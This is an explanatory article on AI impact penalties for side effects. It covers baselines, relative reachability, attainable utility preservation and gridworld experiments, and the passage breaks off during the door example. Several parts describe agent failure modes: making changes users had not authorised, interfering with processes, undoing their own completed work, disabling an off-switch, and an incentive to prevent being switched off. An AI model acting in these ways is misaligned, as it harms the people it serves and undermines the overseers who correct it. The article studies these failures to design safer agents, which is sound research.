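# How AI impact measures depend on counterfactuals, baselines and world models

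## How an impact penalty works

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI system changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such formulas to prevent side effects, which are changes a system causes that its task did not call for. The plan is to multiply the score by a weight and subtract the result from the reward the system earns for its task, so that needless change lowers the total even if nobody anticipated that particular change. Most of the technical work dates from 2016 to 2021, and much of it concerns what the change should be measured against. Depending on that choice, the same agent may rescue a vase, rescue it and then break it, or stand still.

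*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the field's standard example, a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Its designer rewards it only for moving the box, which implicitly gives the vase zero value. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list everything.

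Language-model agents that handle email and calendars have the same trouble today. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks each and logged every change they made. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. Among runs that achieved the goal, the share was 12.8%. Much of that comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation; on the unambiguous tasks it was 4.1%. The researchers could count violations only because they had listed the permitted changes for each task, whereas an impact measure is supposed to work without such a list.

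### The frame problem

A similar list had already caused trouble in logic-based AI, where researchers described the "frame problem" in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules only imply that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. One can add rules that moving preserves colour and painting preserves position, but M actions and N properties would need almost M × N such rules, each stating something an action does not change. Logicians wanted a compact way to state the "common sense law of inertia", the default that an action leaves a property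 unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. They now have several workable methods, and the technical problem is more or less solved.

Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that avoiding side effects resembles the frame problem in logic. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) develops the comparison by splitting reward into a task part and an environment part, which has to cover everything the agent should leave alone. Solutions to the frame problem don't supply the environment part, because they describe what does stay the same after an action, and a robot's designer has to specify what ought to. A robot that predicts perfectly that a path will break a vase still takes that path if its reward function gives the vase no value. An impact penalty can be thought of as a law of inertia for rewards, under which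 the agent leaves things as they are unless disturbing them brings enough task reward.

### Reward minus penalty

The formulas come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* is a description of the agent's world at one moment. At each time step the agent observes the state, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The world then moves to its next state, possibly partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from there on. Value depends on the reward function, so a state can have a high value for one goal and none for another. The agent can also choose a *no-op*, the action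 of doing nothing for one time step.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at time $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that $s_{t+1}$ is compared with. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and β is the weight.

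Krakovna and colleagues use two tasks to show what the weight is for. In the first, the agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, however high its reward.

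With a suitable penalty weight β, the agent avoids breaking the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that breaking the vase or the eggs scores a deviation of 0.5 and everything else scores 0. The short path to B, which breaks the vase, earns a reward of 1, and the detour earns 0.9. Making an omelette earns 1, and not making one earns 0. After the penalty, the short path yields 1 − 0.5β, so the agent takes the detour if β is above 0.2. The omelette also yields 1 − 0.5β, so the agent still cooks if β is below 2. Any weight between 0.2 and 2 therefore gives the right behaviour on both tasks.

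Nothing guarantees that such a window exists, or that a designer will find it. Lindner and colleagues point out that the obvious procedure, starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, can skip the window and turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. A workable weight may also suppress some useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among the favours designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. That penalty targeted a harm the researchers had already identified, and a penalty on change in general would presumably discourage more harmless acts.

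### Three baselines

Most proposals take the baseline $s'_t$ from one of three places:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began, $s_0$.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent followed a default policy, usually repeated no-ops, from the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

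For example, a robot might start work at noon in a room with a wall clock, move a chair at 12:05 and switch off a lamp at 12:10. The starting-state baseline is the room at noon, so the chair, the lamp and the hands of the clock all count as deviations. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be at 12:10 if the robot had done nothing since noon. The clock would still have reached 12:10, so only the chair and the lamp count. The stepwise baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing at 12:10. The chair would already have been moved, so only the lamp counts.

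The first baseline can therefore give an agent reason to stop processes it did not start (interference), and the second can give it reason to undo its own work (offsetting). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third so that the agent is penalized once for each action and not at all for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the same reasons. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that some version of "the agent takes no action" is still the usual reference point in research on side effects.

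### Relative reachability

The next choice is the deviation measure. One natural idea is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, the maximum picks the best policy, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. A state three certain steps away has reachability $\gamma_r^3$, and a state that the agent can never get to has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance stops mattering, and $R$ is simply the best chance of ever arriving.

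One could then penalise $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the "unreachability" of the baseline, but this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show this problem in a small world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box sideways, where the box can still be moved, or down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. Either push makes the exact baseline unreachable, because even if the agent pushes the box back from the side, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. The penalty is the same for both pushes, so under all three baselines the agent took the shorter route and jammed the box in the corner.

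*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead of one:

$$\text{loss}(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{\text{loss}(s)}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For each state $s$, the formula takes the reachability of $s$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. Taking the maximum with 0 counts losses and ignores gains. The penalty is therefore the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state.

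A world with four states is enough to compute it. A robot stands at the near or the far end of a room, and a vase between the two ends is whole or broken. In one step the robot can cross by going round the vase or by going through it, which breaks it. The robot starts at the near end with the vase whole. Nothing else in this world moves, so for the robot's first step all three baselines are the same state: near end, vase whole. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$ the reachabilities are:

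| From | near, whole | far, whole | far, broken | near, broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (no-op) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After going round | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| After going through | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the robot goes round, the losses against the baseline are 0.1, 0, 0.09 and 0, and the deviation is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. If it goes through, the losses are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the deviation is 1.9 / 4 = 0.475, ten times as much. Without discounting, every nonzero entry in the table becomes 1, so going round scores 0 and going through scores 0.5, the number assumed for the vase above. These scores depend on the states including the vase. If the states included only the robot's position, there would be two of them, and both routes would score 0.05.

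### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure change by what the agent could achieve rather than by where it could go. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of *auxiliary rewards* $R_1, R_2, \dots$: goals that the agent is not given to pursue and that serve only as measuring instruments. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the definitions are

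$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward, and λ weights the penalty, as β did before. The comparison with ∅ uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The bars denote absolute value, so the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses.

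In the same room, suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 for every step that begins with the vase whole. If the robot does nothing or goes round, it can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it goes through the vase, it collects 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards. The second gives 1 for every step that begins with the robot at the far end. If the robot does nothing, these rewards can start two steps from now and total 8.1. After either crossing, they start one step from now and total 9. So the penalty for going round is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, all of it from a gain, and the penalty for going through is 9 + 0.9 = 9.9. Dividing by SCALE, which is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1, gives scaled penalties of about 0.05 and 0.55. With the task rewards from before (1 for the short path, 0.9 for the detour) and Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, going through yields 0.63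 and going round yields 0.87, so the robot goes round.

PENALTY is divided by SCALE because the size of a reward function is arbitrary, and multiplying it by ten doesn't change the best policy. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten also multiplies both PENALTY and SCALE by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the best policy either, but it does change this version of SCALE. If the robot receives an extra 1 per step under both auxiliary rewards, SCALE rises to 38.1 while PENALTY stays the same, so the scaled penalty for breaking the vase drops from 0.55 to 0.26. Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead, in which case neither change affects the scaled penalty.

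In the experiments, scaling also puts an upper limit on useful values of the weight λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals. PENALTY for that last step therefore equals SCALE, so the ratio is 1 and a goal worth 1 gives a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes its task.

Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals would also tend to protect its ability to pursue the right one, even if that one is not in the set. This is because the same damage can interfere with many goals. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and damaged factory equipment with every goal that needs the equipment. They drew their auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. This supports the argument,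 but the test worlds had only a few dozen squares, so almost anything the agent could damage affected a large share of all states.

### What both formulas need

Krakovna and colleagues observed that the two measures have the same form:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over a list of things worth being able to do, $V_x$ is the value of a state for that purpose, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines which differences count. Relative reachability and AUP are both weighted sums of differences in value. For relative reachability, the list is all the states, $V_x$ is reachability, each $w_x$ is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and $f$ keeps only losses. For AUP, the list is the auxiliary rewards, $f$ is the absolute value, and each $w_x$ is 1/SCALE, as in Naiff and Goel's (2023) review, *Low-impact agency*.

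Using either measure requires a baseline, a list of states or goals, and a way to predict what the agent could do from the baseline and from its actual state. Naiff and Goel divide the problem of low impact in nearly the same way, into a default world, a measure and a prediction model. Prediction is necessary because the baseline is usually a state that never occurs. An agent can learn Q-values by trial and error without simulating anything, but $Q(s,\varnothing)$ is still a forecast of what would follow if it did nothing. For language-model agents, the forecast is often just a label. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools. The specification treats these marks as advisory hints.

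### The gridworld experiments

Most of the evidence about these choices comes from two sets of experiments in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworld tasks. In four of them, the agent should reach a goal square without causing a side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. In the fifth, it should take a vase off a conveyor belt and not put it back. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. The agent receives 1 for completing the task, and a score hidden from the agent also subtracts 2 if it causes the side effect. Each trial had 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. One AUP agent learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, alongside an ordinary learner with no penalty. The other agents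 were planners that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Some of these were variants of AUP that changed one design choice, using the starting-state baseline, the inaction baseline, or a penalty on losses only.

Turner and colleagues also ran a planner with relative reachability as it was then defined, with an inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses. It differed from AUP in its baseline and in ignoring gains, as well as in its measure, so its failures are not by themselves evidence against reachability as a measure. They acknowledged this, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and absolute differences.

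In a later revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues included the stepwise baseline and varied the design choices separately. They combined the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and a version of AUP's measure, in most cases with and without discounting, and with $f$ counting either losses or all changes. Their main worlds were the box, a vase on a conveyor belt and a dish of sushi on its way to a hungry customer. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate for each pair of state and action. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. A perfect model supplied the outcomes of no-ops. A performance score, hidden from the agent, measured how well it did what the designer wanted, rescaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

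The experiments tested every penalty in every world at eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the weight with the best hidden score. This makes the negative results stronger than the positive ones, because a penalty that failed did so even at the best of its eight weights, while a penalty that succeeded had its weight chosen using a score that no designer would have outside a test.

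## Two conveyor belts: agents that interfere and agents that undo their own work

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it if it reaches the end. The belt moves one square to the right after every action the agent takes. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. On the way, it can either knock the dish off the belt by stepping onto its square or leave it alone, and both routes take the same number of steps. In a companion world, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The Future of Life Institute describes these as two variants of one gridworld, which the researchers designed to expose bad incentives that penalties might create. An agent with no penalty should behave correctly in both.

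### Taking the sushi away

The starting-state baseline compares the agent's present state with one in which the dish is still on the belt. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can't bring the sushi back, so it can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish. The agent didn't cause this loss, but the formula counts it in full because it considers only the two states and what the agent could do from each. The agent can avoid most of the loss by taking the dish off the belt.

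Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 states, 60 with the dish uneaten and 40 with it eaten, and that the agent can reach all of them at the start. If the diner eats the dish, the agent loses access to the 60 uneaten states, and undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of 0.6. If the agent takes the dish away, it can still put the dish back later and let the diner eat it, so it keeps access to the 40 eaten states and 50 of the uneaten ones. It loses the other 10, including the exact starting state, because the belt only runs one way, so the deviation is 0.1. With a weight of 10, the agent's penalty is 6 for each step after the meal and 1 for each step with the dish out of the diner's reach.

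AUP has the same problem with this baseline. Any auxiliary reward that depends on an uneaten dish loses value when the diner eats, and the agent can prevent the drop by taking the dish.

Under the inaction baseline, the diner also eats the dish in the hypothetical world, so leaving it alone scores 0. Taking it away lets the agent reach 50 states that it could not reach from the baseline. This action scores 0 if the measure counts only losses and 0.5 if it counts all changes. Either way, the agent gains nothing by interfering. The stepwise inaction baseline also removes the incentive to interfere, because the belt keeps moving during a no-op.

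Krakovna and colleagues also expect interference from an agent that maximises its *empowerment*, a measure of how much control it has over future states. Such an agent would avoid breaking things, but it would also have a reason to prevent other people's irreversible actions, because those reduce its control too. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline from their review because, they argue, nobody would want so much stagnation in the real world.

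### A definition of interference

Stealing a diner's lunch is plainly interference, but ordinary useful work also changes what would have happened by default, so a definition of interference has to distinguish the two. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, do this by setting the task reward to zero everywhere. They assume that an agent should depart from its default policy only to complete its task. Without a task reward, the agent has no good reason to depart, so if a policy still scores better than the default, its advantage must come from the term meant to prevent side effects.

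In their method, that term is a bonus instead of a penalty. The agent earns it for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching one particular state:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$. $V_i^*(s)$ is the reachability of that task's goal state from $s$, with discount factor γ. $D(s)$ is 1 if the episode ends in $s$ and 1 − γ otherwise. We can think of the current task as having a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, after which the next task begins from whatever state the agent has left the world in.

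With the task reward set to zero, the value of a policy π is the discounted sum of these bonuses:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

Write $\pi'$ for the default policy. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Their example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the world begins in $x_0$. Action $a$ leads irreversibly to $x_1$, while action $b$ keeps the world in $x_0$. The default policy always takes $a$. Here $x_0$ could stand for "dish uneaten", $x_1$ for "dish eaten" and $b$ for holding on to the dish.

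There are two possible future tasks, being in $x_0$ and being in $x_1$. From $x_0$, the agent has already achieved task 0, worth 1, and is one step away from task 1, worth γ. From $x_1$, task 1 is worth 1 and task 0 is worth nothing. So the bonuses are

$$r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) = (1-\gamma)\beta\,[F(0) + \gamma F(1)], \qquad r_{\text{aux}}(x_1) = (1-\gamma)\beta\, F(1)$$

Both policies collect $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$ at the start. After that, the default policy collects $r_{\text{aux}}(x_1)$ on every step, which adds up to $\gamma\beta F(1)$. The policy that always takes $b$ goes on collecting $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$, which adds up to $\gamma\beta\,[F(0) + \gamma F(1)]$. Interference therefore pays if

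$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With equal task weights of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the condition is 0.5 > 0.005. Holding on to the dish yields 0.995β, and letting the diner eat yields 0.505β. The agent stops gaining from interference only if task 1 is at least 100 times as likely as task 0. The condition is so easy to meet because an agent that waits in $x_0$ can still do either task, with only a one-step delay on task 1.

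To remove the incentive, the 2020 method runs the default policy alongside the agent, from the same starting state and for the same number of steps. Call the state it leads to $s'$. In a deterministic world, the value of future task $i$ becomes

$$\min\big(V_i^*(s),\; V_i^*(s')\big)$$

so the agent gets no credit for options that would have disappeared anyway. In the example, $s'$ is $x_1$ from the first step on, and being able to reach $x_0$ no longer counts. Holding on to the dish now yields 0.500β, against 0.505β for the default.

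No policy can collect a larger modified bonus than the default policy, because the minimum can never be larger than $V_i^*(s')$, which is what the default policy collects. Krakovna and colleagues proved this for deterministic worlds, where that bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Comparing an agent's effects with those of a default policy is harder when chance is involved. Suppose the default policy is to stay put in a room, and 10% of the time a person comes in and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the person break the vase in those cases, and should not break it itself in the other 90%. The comparison should therefore be with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not an average over all occasions. In a simulator, one can make this comparison by running the default policy with the same random seed. Krakovna and colleagues left open how to do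 this outside a simulator.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the sushi, but it creates a different problem in the vase world. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have reached the end of the belt and broken. After a rescue, the intact vase therefore counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty on every remaining step. It receives the reward only once, when it rescues the vase.

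Episodes in this world last 20 steps. Suppose the agent lifts the vase off the belt just before it would have broken, with 16 steps left, and from then on receives a penalty of 1 for each step the vase is intact. An agent that keeps the vase off the belt ends with 50 − 16 = 34, while one that puts it back, so that it breaks two steps later, ends with 50 − 2 = 48.

Changing the weight doesn't fix this. With a penalty of β per step, the agent's total is 50 − 16β if it leaves the rescued vase off the belt and 50 − 2β if it puts the vase back. Putting it back scores higher at every positive weight, and raising the weight widens the gap. Above β = 25 the agent stops putting the vase back, but only because both totals are negative and it no longer rescues the vase at all.

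Turner and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a factory, where a robot builds a car and immediately takes it apart again. An agent can also have reason to undo its work without having earned a reward first. Naiff and Goel point out that it may have acted before it had any low-impact objective. The inaction baseline then gives it reason to undo as many effects of its past actions as it can, regardless of the harm this causes.

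Lindner and colleagues trace undesirable offsetting to the way designers write rewards. People want the vase off the belt so that it will stay whole, but the reward is for taking it off. In all but the simplest tasks, a designer cannot assign a reward to every consequence that makes the task worth doing, so most of these consequences have a reward of zero. The penalty then applies to them as it would to any other change, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, much like a scratch on the floor.

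The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by restarting the comparison at every step. When the agent lifts the vase, the baseline compares this with a no-op, which would have let the vase break, and the agent receives a penalty of, say, 1. From the next step on, the vase is already safe in both the actual world and the baseline, so doing nothing incurs no further penalty. Keeping the vase yields 50 − 1 = 49.

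Putting the vase back doesn't cancel the penalty of 1. If the penalty accounts for the vase breaking a little later, which requires an inaction rollout (a simulated future in which the agent does nothing further), putting it back is a second deviation and the total drops to 48. The penalty applies to each action once, at the same time as any reward for that action, so the agent has no ongoing penalty to escape. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which generalises AUP, still measures impact against a designated baseline action in each state.

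One could also keep the inaction baseline and change the reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this in 2020, because some offsetting is useful and the stepwise baseline removes all of it. The agent would get a reward in every state where the task is done, which here means every step with an intact vase. If that reward is 2 a step and the penalty is still 1, an agent that keeps the vase intact for 16 steps earns a net 16, and one that lets it break after two steps earns 2. The reward has to exceed the penalty, because at 0.5 a step the agent would lose 0.5 for each step the vase is intact and would leave it on the belt.

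Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this remedy:

- The states after completion may have side effects of their own. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless.
- Many tasks have no distinct finished state, and the agent collects reward at various points along the way.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

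They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem. I think the second objection is the least serious one for the vase, because "intact" is easy enough to specify, but it applies to most work people would want an agent to do.

### What the agents did

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. The lower score is unsurprising, since nothing in the task reward favours the route that spares the dish. Every penalty did well in the sushi world with the inaction and stepwise baselines, and in the vase world with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. All the failures came from the other two combinations:

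| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability, discounted | leaves the dish | puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | leaves the dish | keeps the vase |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | takes the dish | puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | takes the dish | puts the vase back |
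| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | takes the dish | keeps the vase |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | takes the dish | puts the vase back |
| AUP's measure, discounted, losses only | takes the dish | mixed |
| AUP's measure, discounted, all changes | takes the dish | puts the vase back |

Unreachability passes the sushi test because its penalty is always at the maximum of 1, since the exact starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does. A constant penalty at every step gives the agent no reason to prefer one route to the other. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both sets of experiments, says that the measure arguably passes "for the wrong reason". The same insensitivity made the agent jam the box into the corner.

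Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting for a better reason, at least when it counts only losses. Lifting the vase is reversible, since the agent could always put it back and let it break. The agent can therefore still reach every state it could have reached from the baseline, so the loss is 0 and there is nothing to offset.

Discounting brings offsetting back. If a state with a broken vase is now three steps further away, its reachability falls from 1 to 0.99³, or about 0.97. This world has no movement penalty, so avoiding even that 0.03 loss is reason enough for the agent to put the vase back. Counting gains as well as losses also brings offsetting back, because an agent can reach more states with an intact vase than with a broken one. The losses-only version of AUP avoided offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the learning process failing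 to converge.

A deviation measure can hide a fault in the baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability does this here by ignoring all reversible changes, so a designer who wants to penalise those changes too needs the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their planning agents. In the pallet world, their version of the sushi test, AUP with the starting-state baseline interfered to stop the pallet. In their vase world, both AUP with the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed both tests. Because two groups got matching results on these points from separate implementations, a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

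The 2020 experiments tested the effect of a default policy more directly. They used a sushi world in which the quickest route leaves the dish alone, so an agent has to make a detour to interfere. The researchers gave the bonus the highest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for agents with a learned approximation. A designer could choose a weight that way without access to a hidden score. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode:

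| Version of the future-task bonus | Without a default policy | With a default policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 1 | 0 |
| Learned approximation | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

The learned approximation was a small neural network that estimated how well the agent could get from any state to any goal. The agents also had to estimate what would happen if they did nothing. They based this on their own experience of no-ops, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried one. Interference still fell by more than 90%. In the worlds that test for ordinary side effects, adding the default policy did not change the rates, so the learned agents still caused 0.12 side effects per episode in a world with a vase in the way.

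### What each baseline assumes

In both worlds, the belt carries an object to the right, and the object is gone when it reaches the end. The starting-state baseline gives the agent reason to save the object in both, which is right only for the vase. The inaction baseline gives it reason to accept the loss in both, which is right only for the sushi. The two cases differ only in what people want from the belt, and neither baseline contains that information.

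Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a default policy need not be good or safe. It is there to filter out events that the agent did not cause, so that the agent isn't penalized for them. This works well as long as the agent doesn't intervene. If nobody has asked the agent to save the vase and it lets the vase fall, it has had no side effect. But once the agent has intervened, the inaction baseline gives it a reason to bring about the default outcome itself, so it matters a great deal whether that outcome was good.

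Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about how the world came to suit the correct reward function, the one the designers would have written if they had made no mistakes:

- With the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the *state* of the world already suits it when the agent begins.
- With the inaction baseline, the assumption is that the *processes* under way at the beginning suit it, and will lead to good results if the agent leaves them alone.
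- With the stepwise inaction baseline, the assumption is that processes keep readjusting to suit it as the agent acts, mainly because other agents, such as people, respond to what it does.

In the sushi restaurant, the starting state isn't worth preserving because the dish is meant to be eaten, and the diner benefits if the process continues. In the vase world, the starting state is fine but the process would break the vase, so the designer rewards the agent for intervening. After the rescue, someone might put flowers in the vase. The inaction baseline counts the flowers as a further departure from a world in which the vase is broken. Under the stepwise baseline, the vase with its flowers is part of the current state, and the agent would incur a penalty for disturbing it.

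The gridworlds offer little evidence for that last assumption because nobody in them responds to the agent; the diner, for example, eats whatever arrives. The experiments show that the stepwise baseline removes the incentives to take the sushi and to put back the vase. But it does so by making the effects of each action part of the baseline one step later, whether or not anyone has had a chance to correct them.

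## The open door: effects that arrive later

The stepwise inaction baseline resets at every step, so it can miss harm that takes longer than one step to arrive. In an example Krakovna and colleagues gave in 2020, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still falling, so it is as intact as if the agent had held on to it. When it hits the ground a few steps after that, the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing on its latest step, and the vase breaks in that world too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. They also showed that the usual remedy, which they had recommended a year earlier, fails for an agent that has to open a door.

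### Inaction rollouts

The remedy is to use a model of the world to simulate two futures after each action, one from the state the agent has reached and one from the baseline state. The agent does nothing further in either. If it has just let go of the vase, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the coming breakage as soon as it lets go.

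Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every step. In a world without chance, let $I^k(s)$ be the state that follows from $s$ after $k$ no-ops. The *rollout value* of $s$ is

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state for some purpose $x$, as in the general formula for impact measures, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty uses differences in $RV_x$ instead of differences in $V_x$.

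Suppose $V_x$ is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase will break $m$ no-ops from now, the rollout value is $1-\gamma^m$. The baseline, where the vase never breaks, has a rollout value of 1, so the loss is $\gamma^m$. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 0.81 if the vase breaks in two steps and 0.12 if it breaks in 20.

### The decision at the door

In the 2020 example, an agent at home has to go to the store. To leave, it must open the front door. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The problem has six states:

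| State | Agent | Door | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_H$ | at the house | closed | whole |
| $x_{OV}$ | outside | open | whole |
| $x_{OB}$ | outside | open | broken |
| $x_{SB}$ | at the store | open | broken |
| $x_{CV}$ | outside | closed | whole |
| $x_{SV}$ | at the store | closed | whole |

The agent starts in $x_H$, and if it does nothing it stays there. Opening the door takes it to $x_{OV}$. If it then leaves the door open, the wind breaks the vase ($x_{OB}$) and the agent ends up at the store with a broken vase at home ($x_{SB}$). If it closes the door ($x_{CV}$), it ends up at the store with the vase intact ($x_{SV}$). A sensible designer wants the agent to close the door.

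To see what each penalty does, count a deviation of 1 whenever the vase is broken on one side of the comparison and whole on the other, and ignore everything else, including the door itself. Let the rollouts run long enough to include the breakage, without discounting. Over the three steps to the store, the penalties add up as follows:

| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
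| Stepwise, no rollouts, losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts, all changes | 1 | 2 |
| Inaction baseline | 2 | 0 |

Without rollouts, the agent receives no penalty for the broken vase. Opening the door doesn't break it immediately, and by the next step it would break even if the agent then did nothing.

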